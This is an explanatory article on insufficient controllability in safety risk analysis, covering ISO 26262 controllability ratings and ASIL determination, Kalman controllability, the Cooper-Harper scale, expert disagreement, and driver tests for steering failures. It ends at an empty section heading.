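# Insufficient Controllability in System Risk Analysis

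## What controllability means in a risk analysis

In the risk analysis of cars, aircraft, weapons and other automated systems, controllability concerns whether someone can still prevent harm once the system starts to misbehave. Insufficient controllability is the finding that nobody can, or that nobody can reliably enough. The phrase is descriptive, and no standard appears to define it. The standards and papers closest to it use "controllability" and its opposites for a score that analysts give to a dangerous situation, a feature that a machine has or lacks, and a dangerous condition that a machine can get into. In a doctoral thesis on driving automation, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) traced several origins of the word and concluded that the car industry needs to define it precisely.

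### One fault in a car

A lane-centring system keeps a car near the middle of its lane. Sensors detect the lane markings, and a control module compares the car's position with its intended path and corrects the steering. An electronic fault could make a small correction too large or send it the wrong way, steering the car towards oncoming traffic. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on whether the driver notices the pull and turns the wheel back before the car leaves the lane.

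Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) analysed this fault for the US road safety agency NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. They followed ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and their analysis uses most of the field's vocabulary. *Harm* is physical injury to people. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here a steering adjustment that carries the car out of its lane. The same adjustment in an empty car park would hurt nobody, so analysts combine the hazard with an operating situation, such as driving at 40 to 100 km/h on an undivided highway, and call the combination a *hazardous event*. *Severity* is an estimate of how badly people would be injured if the event ended in a crash. *Exposure* is the likelihood of being in that operating situation. Becker and colleagues expected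 a head-on collision on the undivided highway and gave it the highest severity class. They also gave the driving situation the highest exposure class, because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions.

These definitions are narrower than they look. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a hazard in ISO 26262 has to come from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour the designers did not intend. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when every part works, such as when a camera mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment as a loss. The distinction between a broken part and a fooled camera hardly matters to the driver of the drifting car, who has to make the same steering correction in both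 cases.

The driver and the control module both control the steering. Each is part of a *control loop*, in which a controller observes a process, decides, acts on the process, and observes the result as feedback. When the module's loop goes wrong, the driver's loop is the remaining protection, provided the driver is in it. Monkhouse found that the car industry's approach to safety had long assumed that the driver is always in control and aware of the surroundings.

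The usual *safe state*, an operating mode without unreasonable risk that a system enters after a failure, depends on the same assumption. Car makers have mostly chosen to shut the failed function down. If the lane-centring module detects its own fault, it switches off, warns the driver and leaves them to steer, which is safe when they are ready to take over.

How ready drivers are depends on the *driving automation level*, a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must keep watching the road. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A level 3 driver need not watch the road but must take over when alerted. A level 4 system drives without needing a human under certain conditions, and a level 5 system does so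 under all conditions. Becker and colleagues split level 2 in two because reports of misuse had persuaded them that some level 2 drivers do not watch the road. For a lane-centring system that steers too little, they called for moderately strict development if the level 2 driver was engaged, and for the strictest development in the standard if the driver was not.

### Three meanings of insufficient controllability

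In ISO 26262, controllability is a rating. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025) reproduces the standard's definition, which is the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside help. Those persons include passengers and people near the car, such as a pedestrian who can jump clear. Analysts choose one of four classes, and insufficient controllability means a bad rating. Becker and colleagues chose the worst class for the level 3 car drifting across the undivided highway, because a warning might come too late for an inattentive driver. The rating depends on both the event and the assumptions around it. Becker and colleagues note that an unintended swerve may get a milder overall risk grade when the brakes cause it than when the steering does, because in the braking case the analyst assumes the driver can still steer to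 correct it.

Controllability can also mean the property of a machine that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. International standards for AI systems use the word in this way. A lane-centring system has this property, at least in part, if it has a working off switch and its steering torque is limited to what the driver can overpower. Becker and colleagues mention 3 newton-metres as an example of such a limit. A system designed without one lacks part of this property from the start, even if no fault ever occurs. Insufficient controllability in this sense resembles what *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) calls an AI hazard, an underlying cause of a system's failure to do what its designers intended. The paper lists 24 such causes, from incorrect data labels to concept drift, but insufficient controllability is not among them.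 The nearest entry is "inappropriate degree of automation", which the paper describes in terms of unexpected behaviour and unreliability, without mentioning the means of intervention.

Some analyses treat the loss of control as itself a hazard. This fits a systems engineering definition that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies to advanced AI, in which a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In a case study of a remotely controlled machine on a work site, the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* lists "insufficient ability of machinery to be slowed down, stopped and immobilized" as a hazard, alongside the machine coming too near to people. Becker and colleagues list a similar hazard, an improper transition of control between driver and system, which covers a lane-centring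 function that fails to disengage when the driver asks it to. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, defines a system as "out of control" when it can no longer receive or execute feasible control instructions, and classes that state as unsafe.

Insufficient controllability can mean a poor rating, a missing property or an out-of-control state, and the meaning determines where the finding belongs in the analysis and how to respond to it. A rating modifies the risk of another hazard, such as leaving the lane, so it is meaningful only once the analyst has named that hazard. A poor rating calls for more rigorous development of the function or a design whose failures are milder. A missing property is a cause, and the remedy is to build the property in. An out-of-control state is itself the hazard, so the system needs a constraint that keeps it from entering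 that state and a way to leave it if the constraint fails.

One design flaw can appear in all three places. If the module has no torque limit, the analyst can record a missing property. If the module then jams the steering to one side while the driver pulls the other way, the car is in a hazardous state, and the resulting event is rated uncontrollable. An analyst who enters these as three separate problems has counted one problem three times. Combining the meanings is legitimate, though, if the analyst keeps track of who can still do what. Becker and colleagues rated the controllability of their improper-transition hazard and found it less serious with an engaged driver than with an inattentive one. That makes sense if a driver whose off switch has failed may still overpower the wheel or brake. The hazard is then the loss of one means of control, and the rating covers those that remain.

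### Kalman's controllability

Controllability was a mathematical concept in engineering before it was a rating in the car industry. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960. It concerns whether a system's inputs can, in principle, move the system where one wants. Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* calls a state controllable if some control signal, applied for a finite time, brings the system from that state to its equilibrium. A system is completely controllable if all of its states are controllable. Gilbert (1963) quotes a more general wording, in which some control action can take the system from any initial state to any desired state in finite time.

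For linear systems there is an exact test. Write the system as ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is a list of n numbers describing the state, u is the input, and the matrices A and B describe how the state changes by itself and under the input. The system is controllable if and only if the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. B contains the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately, AB those that it reaches through the system's own dynamics, and so on.

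The drifting car makes a two-line example. Let y be its sideways distance from the lane centre, ψ its small heading angle, v its constant forward speed and u the rate of turn that the steering produces:

ẏ = vψ
ψ̇ = u

Here B is the column (0, 1) and AB is the column (v, 0). The two are independent whenever v is not zero, so the rank is 2 and the moving car is controllable. Steering directly changes only the heading, but the heading changes the position. With v = 0 the rank drops to 1, so steering cannot move a parked car sideways. In Kalman's subtler example of an uncontrollable system, one input drives two identical processes, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u, and the difference between them decays at a fixed rate regardless of the input.

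The rank test assumes that the input can be arbitrarily large and that control can take any finite amount of time. Kalman noted in the same paper that if the input has a maximum size and part of the system is unstable, control can recover that part only from a bounded set of states. LaValle (2020), in *Classical controllability*, observes that a simple car model can reach any position on an infinite empty plane but may fail to do so once there are obstacles. A lane of oncoming traffic is such an obstacle, but neither refinement accounts for the time a person needs to react.

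Some illustrative numbers show how much that time matters. Let the fault push the car sideways with acceleration *a*. The driver does nothing for a reaction time τ and then steers back, producing acceleration *b* in the other direction. The car drifts ½*a*τ² before the driver acts, and by then has a sideways speed of *a*τ, which takes a further distance to cancel. The largest drift is

½ *a* τ² (1 + *a*/*b*).

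A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. With *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 3 m/s², a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds lets the car drift 0.82 metres and just keeps it in the lane. A driver who takes one second lets it drift 1.67 metres, well into the path of oncoming traffic. The equations, the steering and the rank of the matrix are the same for both drivers, so the car is controllable by Kalman's test in both cases, even though the event is uncontrollable for the slower driver.

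Real reaction times are far less certain than these figures. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a lane departure warning, and other work suggesting that a driver's attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road. No plausible lane is wide enough to allow for a ten-second delay. Designers can more easily limit the fault itself. If a torque limit holds *a* to 1 m/s², the car drifts only 0.67 metres before the driver who needs one second reacts, and it stays in the lane. Monkhouse describes engineers taking the same approach to engine control, where a typical target is that the car must not exceed the acceleration the driver has asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second.

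### Handling qualities and the Cooper-Harper scale

Aviation included the human in the concept earlier, through test pilots' ratings. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) defines handling qualities as the characteristics of an aircraft that govern how easily and precisely a pilot can perform the required tasks. The Cooper-Harper scale runs from 1 (excellent) to 10, and the pilot chooses a rating by answering up to three yes-or-no questions. If the aircraft is not controllable, the rating is 10, which means that the pilot will lose control during some part of the required operation. If it is controllable but adequate performance is not attainable with a tolerable workload, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If adequate performance is attainable, the rating is 4 to 6 when the aircraft is not satisfactory without improvement and 1 to 3 when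 it is.

On the Cooper-Harper scale, whether an aircraft is controllable depends on its mission. Cooper and Harper describe a pilot evaluating a fighter who can keep control only by giving it undivided attention. The aircraft is controllable in a narrow sense, but the pilot may rate it controllable only if control holds through all the tasks of the mission, with enough attention left for other duties. They also explain that measured performance cannot replace the pilot's judgement because pilots adapt. A good pilot may fly a bad aircraft about as accurately as a good one, but with little capacity left for anything else.

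The Cooper-Harper scale is much closer than Kalman's test to what a car safety analyst wants to know, since it involves a person, a task and a limit on what the person can manage, but it still measures something different. Cooper and Harper had pilots rate normal and failed states of an aircraft separately, and told them they did not always need to consider how probable a failure was. A rating of 10 therefore describes how an aircraft flies in a given condition, not how often it will be in that condition or how many people would die. In ISO 26262, analysts look up the controllability class in a table together with exposure and severity, so an uncontrollable event that is rare or mild enough needs no special safety measures.

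## Rating whether people can avoid the harm

In car safety, the controllability rating estimates how likely the people involved are to escape harm after a fault occurs in a particular driving situation. Monkhouse traces the rating to DRIVE (Dedicated Road Infrastructure for Vehicle Safety in Europe), a group of research projects in the early 1990s.

### From DRIVE to ISO 26262

The DRIVE researchers sorted hazardous events into five classes. The mildest, "nuisance only", covered events that could not become accidents, and the worst, "uncontrollable", covered events whose outcome no human action could improve. They related the classes to integrity levels, which are grades of rigour in developing a system, so developers had to work harder to prevent failures that people could do less about.

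Driving is so dangerous that an analyst can imagine a death following from almost any fault. A warning lamp that lights up for no reason might distract a driver, who then hits a cyclist. If analysts graded faults by the worst outcome they could think of, they would rank the lamp alongside a seized steering column. The two faults differ in controllability, which is how likely the driver is to cope. Monkhouse explains that including this probability leaves analysts with a manageable number of combinations to classify.

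The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), based in the United Kingdom, took up the idea in its *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software*, published in November 1994. *Agonising Over ASILs* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) lists the factors that analysts should consider under the guidelines, including people's reaction times, attentiveness, experience and workload, how easily they can recognise the situation, and whether a system hands over control smoothly and noticeably. In 2000, ISO adopted the guidelines with some modifications as an international technical report, *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (ISO, 2000).

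A follow-up project called CAST (Controllability of Automotive Safety Targets) checked the DRIVE assumptions with vehicle simulations. According to Monkhouse, the simulations confirmed that accidents become more probable as controllability falls. The simulation results also correlated with ratings that analysts had made at their desks beforehand. This is direct evidence that experts can judge controllability with some accuracy, though only for the hazards that the project simulated.

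ISO 26262 followed in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) explains why the car industry could not use the general standard unchanged. IEC 61508 assumes some "equipment under control", such as an industrial plant, which engineers can protect with separate safety functions. In a car, the two often can't be separated, because safety depends on how the steering, braking and engine controls themselves behave. ISO 26262 also adds a binding scheme for classifying hazards, which IEC 61508 lacks. The scheme is based on the observation that a hazard in a car does not necessarily lead to an accident.

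Factory safety uses a coarser version of the controllability rating. IEC 61508 includes an optional method called the risk graph, a decision tree in which the analyst considers, among other things, whether people could avoid the hazardous event. ISO 13849, the standard for the control systems of machines, has a similar tree that branches on how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. The avoidance parameter has only two values, "possible under specific conditions" and "scarcely possible". An analyst might choose the first for a worker who can see a slow machine arm approaching and has room to step back, but not for one whose hand is inside a fast press. Choosing the first lowers the required performance level by one step on a five-step scale.

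### The people and the percentages

The rating covers passengers and bystanders as well as the driver, but some accounts of the standard omit passengers and bystanders. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that mentions only the driver's reactions. Under that definition, if a parked car rolls away with nobody inside, the analyst has no one's reactions to rate.

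*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the driver in question as an average driver who is in a suitable condition and has had standard driver training. Analysts therefore cannot assume a test driver's skill, and they need not assume that the driver is drunk.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, reproduce the four controllability classes from the 2011 edition:

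| Class | Description | Drivers or other traffic participants usually able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage given |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more, but less than 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The description "normally controllable" sounds more reassuring than the percentage behind it, since such an event may injure as many as one in ten of the people who face it. Most drivers may still be able to cope with an event in C3. The percentages are also guidance rather than requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part of the standard that contains the hazard analysis, puts its detailed guidance on classification in an annex labelled informative, which means that the annex sets no requirements.

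### Combining the ratings into an ASIL

Analysts combine controllability with severity and exposure to obtain an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0, for situations too improbable to consider, to E4. In the 2011 edition, an E1 situation occurs less than once a year, an E2 situation a few times a year for most drivers, an E3 situation at least once a month for an average driver, and an E4 situation on almost every drive.

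The standard's table, as Khastgir and colleagues give it, covers every combination of the three ratings in which none is zero. QM (quality management) means that the company's normal quality procedures are enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
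| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three class numbers also gives the rating: a sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. Half of the 36 combinations are QM, and only one, S3 with E4 and C3, is D.

The addition works because the classes behave roughly like logarithms. At most 1% of people fail to avoid harm in C1, at most 10% in C2, and up to 100% in C3, so the upper limit grows tenfold with each class. The exposure classes also rise by large multiples. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so the table crudely multiplies the chance of being in the situation, the chance of failing to cope, and the harm that follows. The analogy is weakest for severity, because one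 class of severity offsets exactly one class of controllability even though a fatal injury isn't defined as ten times as bad as a severe one.

Monkhouse points out that the ASIL changes meaning during development. In the hazard analysis it indicates how much risk a hazardous event carries, and later it indicates how rigorously engineers must work. The *safety goal* links these two meanings. It is a top-level requirement to prevent or mitigate the event, and it inherits the event's ASIL. For the hazard of an airbag inflating without a crash, ISO gives the goal that the airbag should deploy only in a crash that requires it.

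Khastgir and colleagues use the standard's table of methods for testing software units to show that the extra rigour costs money. Tests against the requirements are highly recommended at every level. Fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors to see how the software responds, is only recommended from A to C but highly recommended at D. Comparing the code with the model behind it becomes highly recommended at C, and they note that this adds considerable cost.

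### Unintended steering torque at motorway speed

Suppose a fault can make a car's power-steering motor turn the wheels without a command while the car is on a motorway. A crash at that speed could kill, so severity is S3. Ellims and Monkhouse rate fine-weather motorway driving E4, or possibly E3, and this example uses E4. Suppose also that the motor can push the car out of its lane before many drivers can respond, so that fewer than 90% would avoid harm. Controllability is then C3. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which means ASIL D.

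Now suppose the designers choose a weaker motor, whose worst fault tugs the wheel with a force that at least 99% of drivers can resist. Severity and exposure stay the same, because a crash would be just as bad and people drive on motorways just as often, but controllability improves to C1. The sum falls to 8, which gives ASIL B. If the evidence showed only that 95% of drivers could cope, controllability would be C2 and the level would be ASIL C.

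How designers limit the torque affects the rating. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate a system as if its internal safety mechanisms did not exist. A motor that is physically too weak to cause trouble therefore gets a better rating. If a strong motor has a software cap on its torque, the event remains C3 because the cap might fail too, and the cap becomes part of how the system meets an ASIL D safety goal. This may still be worthwhile, since a simple cap is easier to develop to the strictest level than a complicated steering function.

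Ellims and Monkhouse regard controllability as the only one of the three factors that designers can do much about. The change in speed and the geometry of the collision largely determine how badly people are hurt, and driving habits determine exposure. They were developing an electric motor that sits inside a car's wheel. If the motor on one side delivers the wrong torque, the car starts to turn by itself. They treated this deviation as dangerous once the car reaches the edge of its lane, although a crash is unlikely until the car has left the lane and met something outside it. They chose the earlier point partly to protect public trust, because a new technology can lose its reputation over failures that hurt nobody.

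The chosen limit also has to be expressed as something that a control unit can measure. In the thesis, Monkhouse describes how engineers used published limits on how much unintended turning drivers tolerate to set a maximum power difference of 30 kW per tonne between a pair of in-wheel motors. For the 2.3-tonne car that Ellims and Monkhouse tested, that is 69 kW. Monitoring software can check the difference many times a second, and it adjusts the motors or shuts them down if the difference exceeds the limit.

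### Disagreement between experts

All this depends on choosing the right class. Ellims and Monkhouse complain that the standard gives examples instead of a method. Of the 14 compensating actions in its table of controllability examples, 12 amount to keeping the car on its path or braking. The table gives no guidance on how to gather the evidence for a rating.

Khastgir and colleagues tested how far experts agree. They brought together twelve people with experience of car safety assessments, eight of whom had taken part in the technical committee discussions on ISO 26262. Working in three groups, the participants rated two hazardous events involving a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked unexpectedly.

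In the first round, each group reached a different ASIL for each event. The researchers then mixed the groups. Working from the same description of the pod, two of the new groups rated the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist ASIL C, the second-strictest level, and the third rated it QM, which requires none of ISO 26262's special measures.

The researchers then supplied rules for rating severity and controllability. The controllability rules used the pod's speed, its braking ability, the distance to the obstacle and the time left before a collision. In the next round the groups again produced three different ASILs for each event. In the last round they all agreed on ASIL A for the unexpected braking, but partly because different ratings can produce the same ASIL. Two groups had chosen S1 and the third S2, and S1 with E4 and C2 adds up to the same number as S2 with E4 and C1. Controllability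 ratings varied more with the rules than without them, which Khastgir and colleagues think may be because participants interpreted the rules differently.

Agreement among the experts would not have made the ratings correct, either. For a pod that could brake at 0.4 to 0.8 g and was less than 6 metres and less than one second away from an obstacle, the rules prescribed C2 below 11 km/h, C1 from 11 to 16 km/h, and C3 above that. It is hard to see why slowing down from 15 to 10 km/h should make the event less controllable, yet experts who followed the rules perfectly would have rated it that way. Khastgir and colleagues recalibrated the rules after the workshop and warn that rules must be exhaustive or very well explained to remove subjective interpretation.

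Three groups are too few to estimate how often experts disagree in general, and the pod was unusually hard to rate. It had no driver on board, so the participants had to decide whose ability to avoid harm they were rating. Teams that rate a familiar steering fault in an ordinary car probably agree more often. But the missing driver cannot easily explain why the exposure ratings also varied. The researchers had thought exposure so obviously E4 that they supplied no rules for rating it, yet for the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist it varied more than the other two ratings.

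### Incentives and coarse steps

When experts can defend several ratings, the one that costs least to meet is tempting. Khastgir and colleagues state that the cost of rigorous development always pushes the industry towards lower ASILs, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. Controllability is especially open to this bias because a small change in the estimate can lower the ASIL by a whole level. If a team believes that 98% of drivers would cope with a fatal hazard in an everyday situation, the hazard is rated ASIL C. If the team can persuade itself that the figure is 99%, the rating drops to ASIL B.

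Analysts can also lower a rating by defining the situation more narrowly to reduce its exposure, which Ellims and Monkhouse call "salami slicing". A team could replace "driving on a motorway" with "driving on a motorway at night, in heavy rain, beside a lorry". If the narrower situation is E2 rather than E4, an uncontrollable and potentially fatal fault drops from D to B, though the car spends just as long on motorways as before. Some slicing is reasonable. For example, cyclists are hardly ever on motorways, so a low exposure rating for harm to cyclists there is fair. But Ellims and Monkhouse say nobody has settled how far analysts may go.

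The classes are also wide. C2 includes both an event that 90% of drivers can handle and one that 98.9% can handle, but the first injures about nine times as many of the people who face it. C3 is even wider, so a design change that raises the share of drivers who can cope from none to 85% may save many lives without changing the rating. Yet events that 89% and 91% of drivers can handle get different ratings, even though a test with a modest number of drivers could hardly distinguish them.

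Drivers often influence a crash without preventing it. Someone who brakes too late to avoid the car ahead may still halve the speed of impact. Ellims and Monkhouse point out that ISO 26262 has no concept of partial control, because the rating concerns whether people avoid the specified harm. This also makes severity harder to judge. Records of past crashes already include the effect of drivers who braked or swerved, and most of those crashes were not fatal. In British data that Ellims and Monkhouse cite, critical and fatal injuries together accounted for less than 10% of accidents. An analyst who works from crash statistics may therefore find S3 hard to justify, while one who imagines a particular crash at speed will find S3 hard to avoid. Ellims and Monkhouse suggest that rating severity by the worst case would fit best if the standard recognised partial control, and that statistics may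 be the better basis as long as it does not.

Ellims and Monkhouse's main objection is that engineers worry too much about the ASIL and too little about whether the safety goal fits the way people behave. A driver whose front tyres lose grip on ice may instinctively turn the wheel further, which makes the skid worse. If a safety goal assumes that drivers will do the opposite, developing the system to ASIL D rigorously implements the wrong requirement. Ellims and Monkhouse want analysts to begin with simpler questions, such as whether the driver will notice the failure and whether the right response is automatic. Drivers usually steer against a sudden pull automatically, but they have to think to put a moving car into neutral, and in many drivetrain failures they don't have time.

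Similar habits persist in the industry. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, reports that people use the term ASIL too readily without its context and that some treat the standard as a checklist.

### The case for expert judgement

Monkhouse concedes that rating controllability by opinion may seem unscientific, but argues that it is workable for cars, the product it was meant for. Cars have changed slowly over decades, and the driver's controls have stayed much the same for a century, so an engineer who rates a steering fault in a new model can draw on long experience of how earlier cars handled and how people drove them. The correlation that CAST found between desk ratings and simulations supports this argument. The disagreement in the pod workshop does little to weaken it, because no one had comparable experience with driverless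 pods.

Accident records also seem to offer weak evidence that engineers don't routinely overestimate what drivers can handle. If they did, one might expect more crashes caused by electronic faults, but Ellims and Monkhouse cite US data in which vehicle defects contributed to only 2% of accidents, and almost all of those defects were in tyres and brakes. The evidence is weak partly because failures in electronics and software may leave no physical trace for investigators, as Van Eikema Hommes (2016) notes in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*. The low numbers could also mean that the faults are rare, regardless of how well drivers can handle them.

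Van Eikema Hommes compared six standards for NHTSA and concluded that designed experiments could supply better data for both exposure and controllability ratings. More radically, she observed that where no statistically valid probabilities exist, severity could serve as the only measure of risk, much as it does for aircraft software. That would remove the guesswork and the temptation to claim a better class. It would also bring back the problem DRIVE set out to solve, because almost any fault in a moving car can end in a death, and designers would get no credit for making a steering fault gentle enough for nearly everyone to handle.

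For conventional cars, keeping the rating and improving the evidence behind it seems better. The argument from experience for keeping it weakens as products change faster, and especially when the driver no longer drives. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 from driving automation level 3 up.

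### The third edition

ISO is revising the whole standard. Work on Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. Part 3 is to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", where an item is the system or group of systems under analysis.

Other parts have reached a formal vote. On October 14, 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, and another on the Part 10 guidelines. The draft of Part 6, on software, is also out for comment among ISO's members. In 2024, HORIBA MIRA expected the third edition in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change. Until it appears, the 2018 edition remains in force.

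## Testing whether drivers can control a failure

An analyst who gives a steering fault a controllability rating of C2 predicts that at least 90% of drivers would avoid the harm. Engineers can test this prediction by producing the fault in a car or simulator, with ordinary drivers who do not know what is about to happen, and counting how many of them cope. The result can depend on which fault, driving situation, and drivers the engineers choose, and on what they count as coping.

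### Steering failures on a test track

fka's *Standardization-Project Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022) describes a series of such tests. fka is an engineering company in Aachen, and a group of car makers and suppliers hired it to gather evidence for a future German standard. In a steer-by-wire car, no shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. One motor turns the road wheels, and another pushes back on the steering wheel so that the driver can feel what the car is doing. Either motor can fail.

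The group's experts chose six failure patterns, three for each motor, and tuned their strength to each car. There were twelve cases to test, two for each of six cars. In a slalom at 60 km/h, the steering wheel of a compact car locked for a tenth of a second. On a straight at 80 km/h, the road wheels turned from side to side on their own for 2.1 seconds. In a circle at 50 km/h, the steering wheel of an SUV jerked with 23.5 newton-metres of torque for a hundredth of a second, and the driver then lost normal feedback.

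The experts had rated all of these failures C0, the mildest class. For each case, fka tested the hypothesis that ordinary drivers would stay inside a set corridor for a set time after the failure began. If even one driver left the lane because of the failure, fka rejected the hypothesis for that case.

The hardest part was keeping the failures surprising. A driver who has just felt the steering fail expects another failure and reacts differently to it. Testing one failure per driver would have avoided this, but it would have doubled the number of people needed. fka compromised on two failures per driver in random order, one from each motor, in different manoeuvres and chosen to feel different. It planned to invite 28 people to each of the six studies, 168 in all, so that at least 20 valid data sets would remain in each after dropouts and exclusions. It also fixed the criteria for a valid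 data set beforehand. Otherwise, a team could exclude a driver who left the lane by deciding afterwards that the driver had misunderstood the instructions, and a perfect score would be weak evidence that drivers can control the failure.

Staying within a lane corridor is a convenient pass criterion because a driver can fail it without getting hurt. When the harm is a collision, testers need a safe substitute, such as a soft dummy car. They can also follow each run up to the last moment at which braking or steering could still prevent the collision, and fail any driver who has not reacted strongly enough by then. The danger still has to look real, since drivers who see no threat have no reason to react as they would in an emergency.

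### Twenty passes out of twenty

The requirement for 20 drivers comes from RESPONSE, a series of three European projects that ran from 1998 to 2008. Technical limits and worries about legal liability were delaying advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), and car makers wanted an agreed way to show that they had developed a system responsibly. The projects led to the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), a voluntary code released through ACEA, the European car makers' association. The code covers defects, a system's behaviour at its limits and foreseeable misuse, so it also applies when a working camera misidentifies an object.

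The code lists three ways to give final proof of controllability: the judgement of an interdisciplinary expert panel, a test with "naive subjects", or a direct recommendation by the team that developed the system. The test needs at least 20 drivers, all of whom must meet the criterion. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* adopts the same minimum for testing displays and driver monitoring. It explains that if all 20 drivers pass, the result supports controllability for 85% of the population.

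The figure follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the true share of drivers who would cope. If the test drivers are a random sample and do not influence one another, the chance that all *n* of them pass is *p*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*) and *n* = ln 0.05 / ln *p*

With *n* = 20, the bound is 0.861. If only 86% of drivers could cope with the fault, 20 passes in a row would happen about one time in twenty, and less often if the true share were lower. A bound of 90% requires 29 passes without a failure, and a bound of 99% requires 299. In general, *n* passes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*.

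The same formula gives the chance that a system passes the test at all, which depends on how controllable it really is:

| Drivers, all of whom must pass | 95% lower bound | Chance of passing if 95% can cope | If 99% can cope | If 99.9% can cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 29 | 90% | 23% | 75% | 97% |
| 299 | 99% | Under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

The twenty-driver rule falls slightly short for C2 under the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which puts the C2 boundary at 90%. fka's table of the classes puts it at 85%, which agrees with the rule. A team that tests 20 drivers and claims C2 under the 90% boundary must therefore rely partly on other evidence. Testing nine more drivers would be enough to meet that boundary, and would cost little compared with building the test car.

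C1 is much harder to support. Few projects have the resources to test 299 unprepared drivers, and a team that changes the steering software may have to repeat the whole test. Even a fault that exactly 99% of drivers can handle has only a 5% chance of passing. Engineers therefore commonly rely on expert judgement to choose between C1 and C2, and this choice can change the ASIL by one level.

A C0 rating is even harder to support with a test. One lane departure is good evidence against an expert's claim that a failure is merely distracting, but 20 passes support only the claim that at least 86% of drivers can control it. A rule that allows no lane departures also rejects good designs when engineers apply it many times. Suppose 99% of drivers could handle each of fka's twelve failures, and a driver's two runs were independent. The chance that all twelve cases would finish without a lane departure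 would then be 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%.

Testers can allow for one driver to fail if they plan for it, but they then need 46 drivers for a bound of 90% and 473 for 99%. Adding drivers after an unexpected failure until the total looks acceptable invalidates the calculation, because the team would have stopped early if the first result had been favourable. If one driver in a planned group of 20 fails, the bound drops to 78%.

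Counting passes also discards information. Twenty drivers who never stray more than 20 centimetres provide better evidence than twenty who finish with their tyres on the line, though both groups score 20 out of 20. fka recorded how far each car deviated from its track, and engineers can use such measurements to estimate how rare a dangerous deviation would be. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a small sample may completely miss the drivers who matter most, the rare ones with the largest deviations.

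*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), the successor to the RESPONSE code, contains more questions and fewer thresholds. It covers systems at driving automation levels 3 and 4, mainly for motorways and parking. It was developed in L3Pilot, a European project that tested 70 vehicles, and consists of 155 main questions for developers, who can answer "no" if they record their reasons. The questions on controllability include whether an elderly or suddenly ill driver could handle a failure, whether other road users could cope with the car's behaviour, and how drivers' habits change with long use. As in the RESPONSE code, developers may base the final approval on driver tests or expert assessment. The new questions are good, but developers could answer hardly any of them by testing 20 drivers in a single afternoon.

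### Turning driver responses into limits

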